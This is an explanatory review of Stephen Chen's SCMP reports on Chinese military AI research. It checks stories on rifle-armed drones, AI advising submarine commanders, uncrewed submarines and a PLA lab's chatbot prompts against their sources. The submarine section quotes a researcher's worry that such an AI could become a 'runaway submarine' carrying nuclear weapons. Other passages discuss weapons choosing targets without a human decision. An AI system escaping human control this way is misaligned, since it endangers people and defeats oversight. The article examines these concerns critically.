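# Stephen Chen's South China Morning Post reporting on Chinese military AI research

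## Stephen Chen, his newspaper and his subjects

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. He writes about Chinese research, much of it for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, including their universities and institutes. His subjects include drones, radar, hypersonic missiles and the artificial intelligence (AI) that Chinese engineers are trying to build into weapons and command systems. Most of this work appears only in Chinese, in technical journals that few people abroad read. For many readers, Chen's story in English is the first account of a project they see, and quite possibly the only one.

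The SCMP says Chen has worked there since 2006 and, in promoting him, credits him with many exclusives, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". He does cover a wide range of subjects. About two-thirds of 50 stories published under his byline between July 2025 and April 2026, some shared with colleagues, concern weapons or other military technology. The rest include stories on thorium reactors and a gold belt in Xinjiang, and an obituary of the physicist Chen-ning Yang. AI appears in the headlines or opening lines of only a handful of the military stories, so military AI is one part of a much wider beat.

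The newspaper dates from 1903. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, calls it Hong Kong's premier English-language paper. South China Morning Post's *SCMP Appoints Lucy Chen as Head of Data and Strategy*, a company notice, quotes the incoming executive's grander description, "a definitive voice on Hong Kong, mainland China and Asia affairs". South China Morning Post's *Science* page describes its coverage as news of "research and breakthroughs by Chinese scientists", and the tone is as enthusiastic as the word "breakthroughs" suggests. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, bought the SCMP in 2016 and owned it in 2018, when Chen published his stories on AI for submarines. Mainland ownership is a reason for some care, but where a story rests on a journal paper, that paper was already public in China before Chen wrote about it.

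### From a Chinese journal to an English story

A typical Chen story starts with a paper by Chinese engineers. Wang Jiang, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and his team published one on 6 April in *Acta Armamentarii*, a weapons-engineering journal. Chen then told English readers in *China tests AI-powered long-range artillery that can hit a person 16km away* that the team had test-fired its shells repeatedly the previous July, with better accuracy than guns now in use. Chen explained that an ordinary shell can land 100 metres or more from its target, while a guided shell corrects its course in flight. Wang's team used AI to plan that course. A story like this gives an outsider a name, an institution, a journal and a date, which anyone who reads Chinese can use to look for the paper.

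Most of the Chinese papers behind these stories are in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database that includes both good and weak journals. Chinese librarians and universities keep lists of the better ones, known as core journals, but many journals are not on these lists. Chen often calls a journal "peer-reviewed", which is true and useful, but weak journals can be peer-reviewed too. Peer review is also limited for weapons research, because a reviewer can catch an error in the mathematics but cannot repeat the trial.

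The authors' employers are a better clue to what a paper means. Some authors work for the PLA itself, at institutions such as the National University of Defence Technology or the Rocket Force Research Institute. Others work for state arms companies. Meng Hao, who led a study of AI for hunting submarines that Chen reported on in September 2025, is a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, part of the state aircraft maker. Many of the rest work at civilian universities, several of which, including the Beijing Institute of Technology, do a great deal of defence work. A PLA academy has soldiers at hand who might use the result, while a university group may be years away from any customer or may simply have needed a publication.

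When Chen turns an engineering paper into a newspaper story, he can go further than the paper does. He opens *Chinese laser scientist ‘Crazy Li’ arms small drones with metal-cutting beam* with an imaginary scene in which soldiers collapse in a ruined city as a small drone burns their eyes from a kilometre away. The news in the article is that researchers have made a device. In December 2025 Chen reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University had flown a drone behind a tanker drone until it found the tanker and docked with it by itself. The headline put the American homeland within reach of Chinese drone swarms. The test involved two aircraft of unidentified type, and the rest is extrapolation, though editors often write newspaper headlines, so Chen may not be to blame. He also passes on cautions. He wrote that a method of jamming an enemy while sparing one's own troops was still at an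 early stage, and that its feasibility had been checked only by computer.

Other outlets then repeat the story. Some reprint the full text, as the Malaysian newspaper The Star did with an SCMP report on cheap PLA drones, which it published as *China’s military rapidly expands use of low-cost AI-powered drones in ‘phased leap’* (2025). Others rewrite it, and later writers work from those versions. This repetition adds no evidence, since five articles in five countries may all go back to one Chinese paper. Analysts have criticized some of the stories for this dependence.

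Some stories are based on interviews instead. Chen's 2018 report on AI for submarine commanders drew on interviews with researchers, which readers cannot look up in CNKI. His wording does not always make clear whether he is citing an interview or a paper. He often uses the phrase "according to scientists involved in the project", which could mean either. Some stories use both. The South China Morning Post's *China’s robotic dog can shoot like a pro* takes its shooting results from a single journal paper, but its warning that such machines will soon decide for themselves who is an enemy comes from a researcher who asked not to be named.

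Other SCMP reporters also cover Chinese weapons, so people who cite "the SCMP" on the subject may well be citing one of them rather than Chen.

### Intelligentized warfare and the stages of a project

Much of this research is meant to serve a kind of war the PLA calls intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI supports or runs sensing, command and weapons. The term covers software that cleans up a radar signal, and would also cover a machine that chose its own targets. Describing a project as part of intelligentized warfare therefore does not establish how much the AI decides or whether anyone has built the system.

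For the second matter, it helps to ask how far the work has progressed. At the earliest stage there is only a proposal, such as the naval "Great Wall" that Chen described in September 2025, a plan by naval researchers to defend against attacks by thousands of drones with satellites, AI-powered sensors, lasers and missiles. The next stage is computer simulation, in which researchers test a design in a model they wrote themselves. A laboratory test uses hardware, such as the pistol-sized vacuum tube for radar that Chen reported on in August 2025, which produced more than 500 watts on a bench in Beijing. A field trial takes the hardware outdoors, as Wang's team did with its shells. In the last stage, service use, military units operate the system.

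Headlines and parades can blur these stages. In September 2025 the SCMP said in the headline of a story by Chen that China "fields" a prototype of a worldwide missile-defence system. "Fields" suggests that the system is in service, though "prototype" implies a trial at best. The developers said the platform could follow a thousand missiles at once, but Chen also wrote that it was in its early stages. Trucks carried the CJ-1000, a hypersonic cruise missile, through Tiananmen Square on 3 September 2025, so the missile exists in some form. But Chen had to turn to a simulated battle in a PLA war game for an idea of how well it might work.

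### His main themes

The table gives one dated story for each of four themes.

| Theme | Story | Source behind it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and swarms | Chen, January 2026: a drone that fires an infantry rifle | Journal paper; an army academy and a private firm developed the drone | Field trial |
| Satellites | Chen, November 2025: jamming the Starlink satellite network | Modelling by Chinese researchers | Computer simulation |
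| Electronic warfare and radar | Chen, September 2025: an AI-aided aircraft radar | Limited data from a test flight | Field trial |
| Hypersonic weapons | Chen, October 2025: a missile with retractable wings | Peer-reviewed paper by military scientists | Prototype, shown in a photograph |

The missile is the hardest of these to classify, because a photograph is good evidence that somebody built it but no evidence that it has flown at five times the speed of sound.

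The radar story did involve a flight. Under jamming, conventional radar lost the target for about a quarter of the engagement, while the AI-aided radar tracked it almost perfectly. But the aircraft was unidentified and the developers released little data. The test also covered only the jamming the testers chose, so it doesn't support the headline's suggestion that the radar "cannot be jammed".

The finding on Starlink, the American satellite internet service that Ukraine's army has relied on, was close to an admission of difficulty. The researchers modelled jamming it over an area the size of Taiwan and concluded that this would take electronic warfare on an unprecedented scale. The website of the Australian writer John Menadue carried Chen's piece under the title *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*.

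Much of the news on these themes reaches the public by other routes, as reports on drone swarms show. In January 2026 Alcott Wei, another SCMP reporter, relayed a claim from Chinese state television that one soldier can control more than 200 drones. The story appears on the South China Morning Post's topic page *China’s National University of Defence Technology*, named after the university that ran the test. The state electronics company CETC has claimed, also on state television, that one operator can control 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). A broadcast demonstration may show more hardware than a journal paper does, but it usually reveals less about the method.

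### The rifle-carrying drone

Chen (2026), in *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate in 100-metre-range shooting test*, reported that the drone in the table's first row hovered 10 metres up and fired 20 single rounds at a 50-by-50-centimetre chest board 100 metres away. All 20 rounds hit the board, half of them within 11 centimetres of the centre. The story wrongly converts 10 metres to 3.2 feet; the correct figure is about 33 feet. The paper on the test appeared in the *Journal of Gun Launch and Control*, and the developers were Wuhan Guide Infrared, a maker of thermal-imaging equipment, and the PLA's Army Special Operations Academy, as RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese drone scores 100% hits in military tests* (2026) noted.

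Twenty hits out of twenty is a good score but a small sample. A drone with a true hit rate of 86 per cent would hit 20 in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05.

The spread of the shots is more informative. If the shots are normally distributed around the centre and half fall within 11 centimetres of it, the standard deviation is about 9.3 centimetres in each direction. The edge of the board, 25 centimetres from the centre, is then 2.7 standard deviations away. Each shot has about a 98.5 per cent chance of hitting, and the chance of 20 hits in a row is about 74 per cent. The reported spread therefore makes a perfect score likely, but the same drone would miss the same board about once in 70 shots.

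The drone missed once at the shorter range of about 50 metres, where Donlon (2026), in *Armed drone achieves perfect accuracy in Chinese military tests*, reports 19 hits out of 20. The developers blamed a defective cartridge and still claimed a 100 per cent hit rate. They may be right about the cartridge. The scatter should roughly halve at half the distance, and ordinary scatter would then almost never carry a shot off the board, so something unusual probably happened. But a brief aiming fault would look the same to outsiders, and it was the drone's own developers who ruled that out.

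Chen called the accuracy "unprecedented". That may be fair for a drone with an ordinary rifle, since hovering is a harder firing position than standing, but the figure is less startling compared with other weapons. The drone shot about as tightly as the factory standard for the American M16 rifle, which is 12 centimetres, and skilled shooters can halve that. In the robot-dog paper that the South China Morning Post covered, Xu Cheng and his team measured about 5 centimetres on a similar scale at the same distance, with a machine gun firing bursts.

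Getting that far in the air is still an engineering achievement. An ordinary four-rotor drone has to tilt to move, so a gun fixed to its frame cannot point up or down while the drone stays in one place. Cao, Wang and colleagues at Nanjing University of Science and Technology addressed this problem in *Modeling and Control of a Fully-actuated Tilting Quadrotor Gun-armed UAV* (2024), using rotors that tilt independently of the body. They wrote equations of motion, designed a controller and tested both, but only in computer simulation. The live firing by Guide Infrared and the army academy was a clear step further.

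Those developers also began with simulation, modelling recoil and vibration before firing a shot, according to iHLS's *A Rifle-Carrying Drone That Almost Never Misses*, which took its account from another website, Interesting Engineering. They fixed the rifle rigidly to the optical sight, and software corrects the aim for distance, wind and the angle of the drone. Calculating where to point a gun is called fire control. iHLS, Donlon and RBC-Ukraine do not mention AI or identify who picks the target. The drone could count as intelligentized warfare in the loose sense of the term even if a soldier makes every important decision.

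RBC-Ukraine reported the story within a day of Chen and noted that the drone had fired only single shots and that there was no word on whether the army would adopt it. iHLS later replaced the figure of 19 out of 20 with the statement that accuracy "remained similarly high", which it took as a sign of consistent performance.

Better support came from a different manufacturer. In *中国无人飞枪曝光!或重塑步兵作战模式* (1 April 2026), the Chinese news site Huanqiu described two gun-carrying drones that a state arms maker had put on show. One carries an automatic rifle with a 100-round drum in a pod that swivels to follow the target. It smashed beer bottles at 100 metres with automatic fire, which the earlier drone could not do, and then hit a target at 200 metres with five shots out of five. Two separate Chinese groups had now fired rifles from drones and hit their targets, though five shots are too few to show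 much about accuracy, and nobody has reported either manufacturer's drone in service.

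## The 2018 reports on AI for submarines and on bird-shaped drones

In 2018 Chen reported on AI to advise the commanders of nuclear submarines in February, surveillance drones shaped like doves in June, and large uncrewed submarines in July. The three stories rest mainly on what Chinese scientists told the newspaper, with little published research behind them, so readers have to judge them by who the sources were and what has come to light since. A good deal has come to light about the uncrewed submarines.

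### AI for submarine commanders

The South China Morning Post's story of 4 February, *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*, relied mainly on a "senior scientist involved with the programme", who asked for anonymity because the project was sensitive. Chen did not name an institute running the project, a test or a completion date.

The scientist described a decision-support system, software that interprets information or suggests actions to a commander, who still decides. A nuclear submarine's crew of 100 to 300 may spend months confined together, and Chen wrote that the stress could impair a commander's judgement. The existing computers are not much help. Their technology is usually older than the submarine, which can take two decades to get from blueprint to launch, and engineers give up speed to make the electronics withstand shock and heat.

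The most concrete part of the plan concerned sonar. Chen wrote that crew members had interpreted almost all sonar signals themselves until then, and that a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognize patterns from many examples, would now help them. Engineers can turn a sound recording into an image, with pitch on one axis and time on the other, and train such a network to tell a propeller from rain or shrimp. Chen described sonar as a system that sends out pulses, but submarines mostly listen, since a pulse would give away their position. Much of the work is picking out faint sounds in a noisy sea, which neural networks can do well if they are trained on enough recordings. Recordings of an adversary's quietest submarines are presumably hard to get, though.

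Under the plan, the software would not only recognize sounds but also estimate the risks and benefits of a manoeuvre, and even suggest moves that the captain had not considered. Chen did not explain how a sonar network would do that. He pointed to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which in two years came to play much better on a tenth of the hardware, and to its successor AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself. AlphaGo is a fair reason to think that useful AI might fit inside a submarine, a task the scientist compared to "putting an elephant into a shoebox". But it is a poor guide to tactics, because a submarine commander sees almost nothing of the surrounding sea, unlike a Go player, who sees the whole board.

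The scientist said the navy had no plan to shrink its crews and insisted that "there must be a human hand on every critical post". The military most wanted something that would not fail in battle.

The story's most alarming quote came from Zhu Min, a researcher at the Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that if the system developed its own way of thinking, "we may have a runaway submarine" with enough nuclear weapons to destroy a continent. Chen remarked that this sounded like science fiction, and did not say that Zhu worked on the project. He also quoted Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, who saw no such danger for the foreseeable future and said that a crew could switch the AI off at any time, as a driver can with a self-driving car. Zhu's less dramatic remarks are more useful because they suggest that the system was not close to completion.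 He said that AI had been a fashionable word among submarine researchers for a couple of years and that there seemed to be "hope around the corner".

Chen also wrote that the gap in AI between the Chinese and American navies was widening. His evidence was a warning from Joe Marino, the head of an American company that works for the US Navy's undersea command. But Marino was describing what an opponent might do if the United States failed to keep up, and his company stood to gain if the navy acted on his warning.

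### Kania's analysis

Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined the story that month in Defense One's *Chinese Sub Commanders May Get AI Help for Decision-Making*. She began by noting that it was odd for a scientist on a secret submarine project to talk to an English-language newspaper with a mainland owner. She thought this suggested that the authorities in Beijing wanted people to notice the story. They might have meant it as a deterrent signal, since an American admiral who expects Chinese commanders to decide faster may be less willing to fight them. Kania thought it might instead be "technological propaganda" that exaggerated the state of the research, or that it could be both.

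A government has a reason to advertise its research whether it has a working system or only a few promising laboratory results. Either motive would produce the same newspaper story, so even if Beijing did approve the interview, outsiders learn little from that about how far the project had got.

Beijing also may not have approved it. A person speaking without permission would ask for anonymity too, and researchers everywhere like to promote their work. Kania's inference is still reasonable. Kirchberger (2023) points out in *China's Submarine Industrial Base* that every country with submarines classifies the technical details, and she also describes a culture of extreme secrecy in Chinese military affairs.

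Kania nonetheless found the project plausible. Chinese researchers had worked for years on using machine learning to process underwater sound. The state shipbuilder CSIC was making progress on submarines, and one of its chief designers, Wu Chongjian, expected the next conventional submarines to use quantum navigation and intelligent uncrewed vehicles. An authoritative article by the PLA's Joint Staff Department had endorsed using AI to support command. PLA strategists had also been very interested in AlphaGo since it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Kania thought the PLA wanted an "AlphaGo for warfare". She expected AI to help with sonar and target recognition first, and to advise commanders more directly as the technology matured. This is good evidence that the PLA wanted such a system, but not that it had one, and Kania said nobody could verify the account.

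Kania also noticed that Chen did not make clear whether the AI would go on nuclear-powered attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, or on those that carry ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads. Zhu's remark about destroying a continent fits only the missile boats, of which China had six in March 2026. The distinction is important because an error matters more on a missile boat. If the software on an attack boat wrongly reports an enemy close by, the captain may waste a torpedo or start a fight. On a missile boat, the same false alarm could persuade the captain, and then the government, that somebody was trying to destroy part of the country's nuclear force. Kania thought it too early to be alarmed about "killer AI with nukes", but she wanted to know whether the PLA would let AI support decisions about its nuclear weapons at all.

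She also did not think that having a human in charge was enough to guarantee safety. She cited the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose automation created new difficulties for its operators, and warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. This is a good answer to Deng, because an off switch only helps if the captain realizes that the software is wrong.

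### Submarines without crews

Chen's next submarine story, *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era* (22 July 2018), had a named source. It reported that China was developing large, fairly cheap uncrewed submarines that would carry out a mission and return. They would scout, lay mines and even make suicide attacks on enemy ships, and the navy would deploy them in the early 2020s.

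Inquirer Technology's *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge 'strategic advantage'* (2018) quoted Lin Yang, director of marine technology equipment at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, as saying, "Yes, we are doing it." Lin called the submarines a "countermeasure" to similar American ones. He would not give specifications, and said an announcement would come "sooner or later, but not now". An unnamed researcher on a separate project said the submarines would not carry nuclear weapons.

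Lin was in a position to know because he ran the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop new military underwater robots by 2021, according to Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI*. His institute built China's first remotely piloted undersea vehicle in 1981 and a series of fully autonomous ones in the 1990s and 2000s, according to CSET's *Leviathan Wakes*. The word "autonomous" does not imply modern AI. It also covers a vehicle that follows a planned route across the seabed and comes back, which engineers could build long before modern AI existed.

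Chen's account does not make clear how much the new submarines would decide for themselves. In a passage that Asia Times reproduced, he wrote that they would change course to avoid detection, tell civilian ships from warships and "even ram into a high-value target if necessary". They would contact their base only from time to time. Yet the researchers told Chen that commanders would make the final decision to attack. Both could be true if the submarine contacts its base before attacking, or if a commander approves a type of target before it leaves. A human would have much less control in the second case, and Chen did not say which the researchers meant.

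Defense One focused mainly on why Lin had agreed to talk. It discussed the interview alongside a series of Chinese publicity efforts about the navy, including a speech Xi Jinping gave on the deck of a submarine that June. Kania again suspected that the interview was a signal meant to deter, and said that such accounts "should be assessed critically but taken seriously".

If Chen's story was meant as a signal, the message was muddled. Two days later the Global Times, a state-run Beijing newspaper, complained that foreign media were stirring up confrontation, according to Asia Times. The Global Times quoted an unnamed naval expert who said that even if such a submarine had reached the experimental stage, it was "still far from actual deployment". Different parts of the Chinese state may have wanted different things. Or perhaps the story was not a signal, and Lin answered Chen's questions because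 he was proud of his work.

### What has come to light since

China unveiled one such uncrewed underwater vehicle, the HSU001, in 2019. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, written testimony for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Horowitz (2026) said it was only about 5 metres long and better suited to surveillance than to combat. The PLA showed two larger models, each close to 20 metres long, at the Beijing parade in September 2025. Satellite images then revealed even larger vehicles. Horowitz, citing the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, reported that China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea that autumn.

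Chen returned to the subject on 5 April 2026, reporting that a lead scientist had denied China was aiming its largest underwater drones at the American West Coast. The scientist was presumably answering claims like the one in Naval News' *China's New Underwater Drones Could Threaten West Coast U.S*, which says the 40-metre type should have the range to get there. Horowitz puts that range at 18,500 kilometres, or about 10,000 nautical miles. The Pacific is a little over 5,000 nautical miles across, so the drone could reach California but would struggle to return. The denial concerns China's intentions, so it does not contradict the range estimate.

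Chen took the longest vehicle's length, more than 40 metres, from Western media that had studied satellite images. In 2018, Western writers had relied on him. He also seems to have mixed up two vehicles. He called the parade models HSU001 and AJX002, but Horowitz calls the first of them HSU-100 and uses HSU-001 for the 5-metre vehicle of 2019.

The 2018 timetable looks too optimistic. In March 2026 the head of US naval intelligence, Brookes (2026), in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*, still described China's extra-large vehicles as "concepts" and said that Beijing was "pursuing" the AJX002. China's navy may have secretly put some into service, but on the public evidence the Global Times' expert was closer on timing than Chen's sources. Boeing's Orca, one of the US projects that Lin wanted to counter, has also fallen behind schedule, by about five years, according to O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater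 arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*.

China now seems to be preparing to use the vehicles regularly. In September 2026 Sutton identified a 200-metre hull in a Shanghai shipyard, with a hangar and an opening at the stern, as a possible mothership for large underwater drones. *China's Potential Mothership for Underwater Drones Sparks Speculation* (2026) reports that a second analyst, whom the SCMP asked to examine the same images, pointed out a lifting frame that looked made to fit the opening. A month later, Rogoway's *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (2026) reported a smaller ship of the same kind from a yard in Guangzhou. A navy would be unlikely to build two such ships for drones it did not expect to work.

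How much the submarines decide for themselves remains unknown, because satellite images don't show their software. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and O'Connor quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution on the "basic problems of physics" that limit communication with a distant underwater vehicle. A submarine drone on a long mission must therefore steer itself for much of the time. But it could do so by following a programmed route, so this is no evidence that the Chinese vehicles can choose targets. Horowitz, who thinks China may already lead the world in this field, says it is "unclear" whether the vehicles perform as well as they do on paper.

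There is even less evidence about the February story. Brookes described China's submarine fleet class by class and did not mention AI that advises commanders, although a public statement might well leave that out. The closest match in Horowitz's testimony is a plan to use AI that PLA writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine data from seabed sensors, buoys, aircraft and satellites. In 2018 Chen named the navy's growing observation networks as one source of data for the submarine system, so the two ideas might be connected. But Horowitz says the "Deep Blue Brain" is still in development, and it would serve the whole network rather than an individual captain.

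### The Dove drones

The June story, *China takes surveillance to new heights with flock of robotic Doves*, is about bird-shaped drones and has little to do with AI. Chen reported that more than 30 military and government agencies had used drones with flapping wings "and related devices" in at least five provinces. Xinjiang, the heavily policed region in the far west, had used them extensively. He attributed the number of agencies to unnamed sources.

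The named sources made more modest claims. Yang Wenqing, who worked on the drones at Northwestern Polytechnical University, told the South China Morning Post that people were using them but that "the scale is still small". The newspaper could not reach her team's leader, Song Bifeng, but he had told a Chinese engineering journal in April that the Dove and other devices were in use in Xinjiang and elsewhere. The uses he mentioned were environmental protection, land planning and border patrol. That interview is the best evidence in the story, since a reader can look it up and Song gave it before Chen wrote the story.

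Song therefore confirmed that agencies had used the drones, but he did not confirm the number of agencies or Chen's opening warning that a bird overhead could be a drone "monitoring your every move". The Dove weighed 200 grams and flew for at most half an hour at up to 40 kilometres an hour, so it could cover at most 20 kilometres. A military evaluation put the distance at 5 kilometres. Song said that it could not hold its course in strong wind, performed badly in rain and tended to crash into things at low altitude. A police force could use it to watch a street or a stretch of border for a few minutes, but could not use it to monitor a whole population.

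### How others used the stories

Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone put the Dove at the top of its news summary, *Weekly Roundup 6/25/18* (2018). It attributed the figure of more than 30 agencies to the SCMP, but left out "related devices" and Yang's comment about scale. It also said the agencies had used the drones in "law enforcement operations", which is narrower than anything Song had described.

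The National Interest's *We've Got the Details on China's Submarine Drones* treated the report on crewless submarines somewhat more carefully. It stated as fact that China could build and deploy many of them, which Chen's sources had only predicted. But the writer also found the PLA's sudden openness curious and turned to Kania for an explanation.

Chen's 2021 story *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* became part of the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It described a newly declassified paper about an underwater drone. In a field test more than a decade earlier, seemingly in the Taiwan Strait, the drone had found a mock submarine and hit it with a torpedo without human instruction. TWZ's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* attributed the claim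 to the SCMP and hedged it with "apparently" and "may". Futurism's *China developed autonomous killer robot submarines* used "reportedly" for the dates, but called the story a "revelation that autonomous killer drones already exist".

That is too strong, even if Chen described the test correctly. The researchers chose the target and the place, and homing torpedoes have steered themselves onto ships since the Second World War. A machine that decides by itself, among real ships, whether to fire would be new. Dryad Global's *China tested submarine hunting underwater drone a decade ago* also noted that the journalist David Hambling could not find the paper on the journal's website. The journal may not have listed a paper that had been secret, but nobody could check Chen's account without it.

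It is harder to tell whether Chen's reports have influenced officials. Brookes told the commission that China's extra-large vehicles could carry out reconnaissance, lay mines and make one-way attacks, much the same uses Chen listed in 2018. But Brookes cited no sources, and any navy might think of those uses. The commission gave undersea competition a chapter in its 2026 annual report, and its chairman, Randy Schriver, said that America's decisive undersea advantage was eroding (Demarest, 2026, *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage*). Horowitz cited satellite-image analysis, the trade press and think tanks in his 18 footnotes for the commission, but never the SCMP.

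## Two 2024 reports compared with the papers behind them

Unlike the 2018 stories, two SCMP stories from 2024 rely on published papers, but both go well beyond what the researchers wrote. The April story, about an American computer module and hypersonic weapons, carries Chen's byline. It is unconfirmed whether he wrote the January story, about Chinese chatbots, so its errors are best attributed to the newspaper.

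### Three questions for two chatbots

On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported in *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* that a PLA laboratory was using two large language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark, to teach a military AI about human enemies. The newspaper originally wrote that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its own AI and the two models.

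The paper behind the story, *Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2024), describes a design for software that would take in the state of a battlefield and predict what happens next, with separate components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. The team works at the PLA's Information Engineering University, and a research institute of the state shipbuilder publishes the journal, *Command Control & Simulation*. Zichen Wang, who writes the newsletter Pekingnology, translated long passages of the paper in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, including one in which the team calls its work "a preliminary idea and attempt".

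They tried out the idea with three prompts, using a ready-made language model in place of the memory and taking its answers as the opponent's next move. The first prompt, to Ernie, listed Libyan missile brigades around Tripoli, American aircraft including 24 F-111F bombers, and targets including Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters. It asked how the Americans would organize a quick attack, assuming they would destroy the air defences before bombing the main targets. Ernie divided the aircraft among the tasks. They then asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the plan. Ernie's answer included massing air defences around likely targets, jamming American aircraft and cooperating with countries such as Russia.

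The South China Morning Post described this as a simulation of an American invasion of Libya in 2011, in which the models "successfully predicted" the next American move. But the US Air Force retired the F-111F in the 1990s, and the details match its April 1986 raid on Tripoli. Pekingnology correctly dates the operation to 1986 but mistakes it for a naval clash in the Gulf of Sidra a month before the raid.

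The prediction was not very impressive either, since the researchers had given Ernie the targets and both phases of the attack. They had also asked for the route of the American reconnaissance flights, but the part of the answer they printed does not include one. Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia pointed out that Ernie might have learned about the raid in training, though its answer did not fit 1986, when Libya would have turned to the Soviet Union. Sun's team were also disappointed. They found the answers too general and concluded that such predictions were not yet good enough for the purpose.

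For the third prompt, Sun's team gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where six forces of the American-led coalition would go next. The newspaper wrote that the military AI had created the map. Sun's team wrote that the map came from a classic battle, and Wang found two identical maps in public sources. The newspaper also reported that maps improved the models so much that their predictions "met practical application requirements". In the evaluation that Wang translated, the researchers say only that the answer was more specific and therefore helpful. The answer was also largely wrong, since Spark predicted that four of the six forces would head towards Hafar al-Batin, in Saudi Arabia, behind the coalition's own lines.

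### From "fully automatic" to "free of human involvement"

The newspaper's most alarming claim was that the exchange between the military AI and the chatbots was "completely free of human involvement". The phrase goes back to the Chinese word 全自动 ("fully automatic"). Sun's team used it to define their idea, in which a machine would combine the likely moves of both sides and work out the result fully automatically. The newspaper reported this definition as something the laboratory had already done.

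Wang blames the translation and argues that the word means "of its own volition" in this passage. That isn't convincing, because "free of human involvement" is a fair translation of "fully automatic". The newspaper's error was to mistake a proposal for a test.

Sun's team made the mistake easy to make. They wrote that "an agent" had described the Libyan battlefield in natural language, as if the agent existed. They did not say in the next sentence who composed the prompt, and Wang added the bracketed "we" in his English version. He is almost certainly right that people typed the questions, but his claim that there was no military AI goes a little too far. Some of the same researchers had been publishing on software agents for simulated battles since 2022, so they may well have had an AI of their own, though they did not report any test that connected one to Ernie.

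The newspaper did caution that the work was preliminary, that Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague and that the team had given no details of the link between the two systems. Because those details were missing, an editor should have asked how the newspaper knew that the link was physical.

### Baidu's shares and the correction

Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 11.5 per cent to close at HK$100.50 on Monday 15 January, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. Pekingnology put the loss at HK$36 billion (about US$4.6 billion). Investors feared that the United States would sanction Baidu as it had the telecommunications company Huawei, AP reported in *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024).

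Part of Monday's fall in Hong Kong reflected Baidu's 7 per cent drop in New York on Friday, after the Hong Kong market had closed. At eight Hong Kong shares to one New York share, Monday's close in Hong Kong was only about 5 or 6 per cent below Friday's in New York. The story may also have caused the New York drop, since it appeared on Friday.

Baidu had told the newspaper on Saturday that it had no affiliation with the university and knew nothing about the project. In its formal statement on Monday, Baidu (2024) added that the researchers had used functions open to anyone and that it had provided them no tailored service. According to OODA Loop's summary of a news report, an online link to the paper still worked in mainland China but produced an error message in Hong Kong and Taiwan, so investors in Hong Kong would have struggled to check the claims against it.

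The SCMP first removed the words "physical link" without explanation and later added a correction. In 2024 Wang timed the correction at 6.04 pm on Monday, but in Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* (2025) he put it on Tuesday afternoon, after his own article. The Monday date is right, because Baidu mentioned the correction in a statement issued at 7.49 pm Hong Kong time that day, and Goldstein (2024), in *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling*, described the correction's contents less than an hour later. Wang published his article early on Tuesday, so it cannot have prompted the correction, although his 2025 account could give that impression.

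The correction withdrew the claim that mattered most to investors and added that there was "no dedicated line between the two", but it left the rest of the story largely unchanged. In the amended version, the laboratory still tests its own AI on Ernie without human involvement, and the Libyan scenario is still set in 2011. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.3 per cent on Tuesday after analysts called the selling excessive, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Two days after the correction, Blair (2024) reported in *US "will probably sanction" Baidu despite Chinese military AI denials* that other analysts still expected trouble.

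The claims that the newspaper did not correct kept spreading. The website Interesting Engineering retold the story, and iHLS's *China's New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* repeated its claim that the process needed no human involvement. The research papers *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* and *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, both from 2024, also cite Interesting Engineering's version. The second paper's reference list gives that version's title as "China have built an AI army general using LLMs like Chat-GPT". According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, the PLA has very likely adapted language models for intelligence work, but Sun's three prompts are evidence of little more than interest.

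### An Nvidia module and a hypersonic engine

In *Tech war* (16 April 2024), Chen also described research as existing hardware. He wrote that Chinese researchers had installed a Jetson TX2i, a small computer module made by the American chip company Nvidia, in a hypersonic aircraft capable of more than seven times the speed of sound. He added that their "step-by-step guide" would allow anyone with a cheap AI chip to improve a hypersonic weapon.

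Sun Ximing's team, from Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute, had written a faster computer model of a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. The engine's controller has to keep adjusting the fuel, and could do this better if it could calculate conditions inside the engine during flight. Because a detailed three-dimensional calculation would take far too long, the team used a one-dimensional model, which follows how the flow changes along the engine's length and ignores differences across it. Even that was too slow for an onboard controller, so they divided the work between an ordinary processor, which handles steps that must be done in order, and a graphics processor, which does many simple calculations at once.

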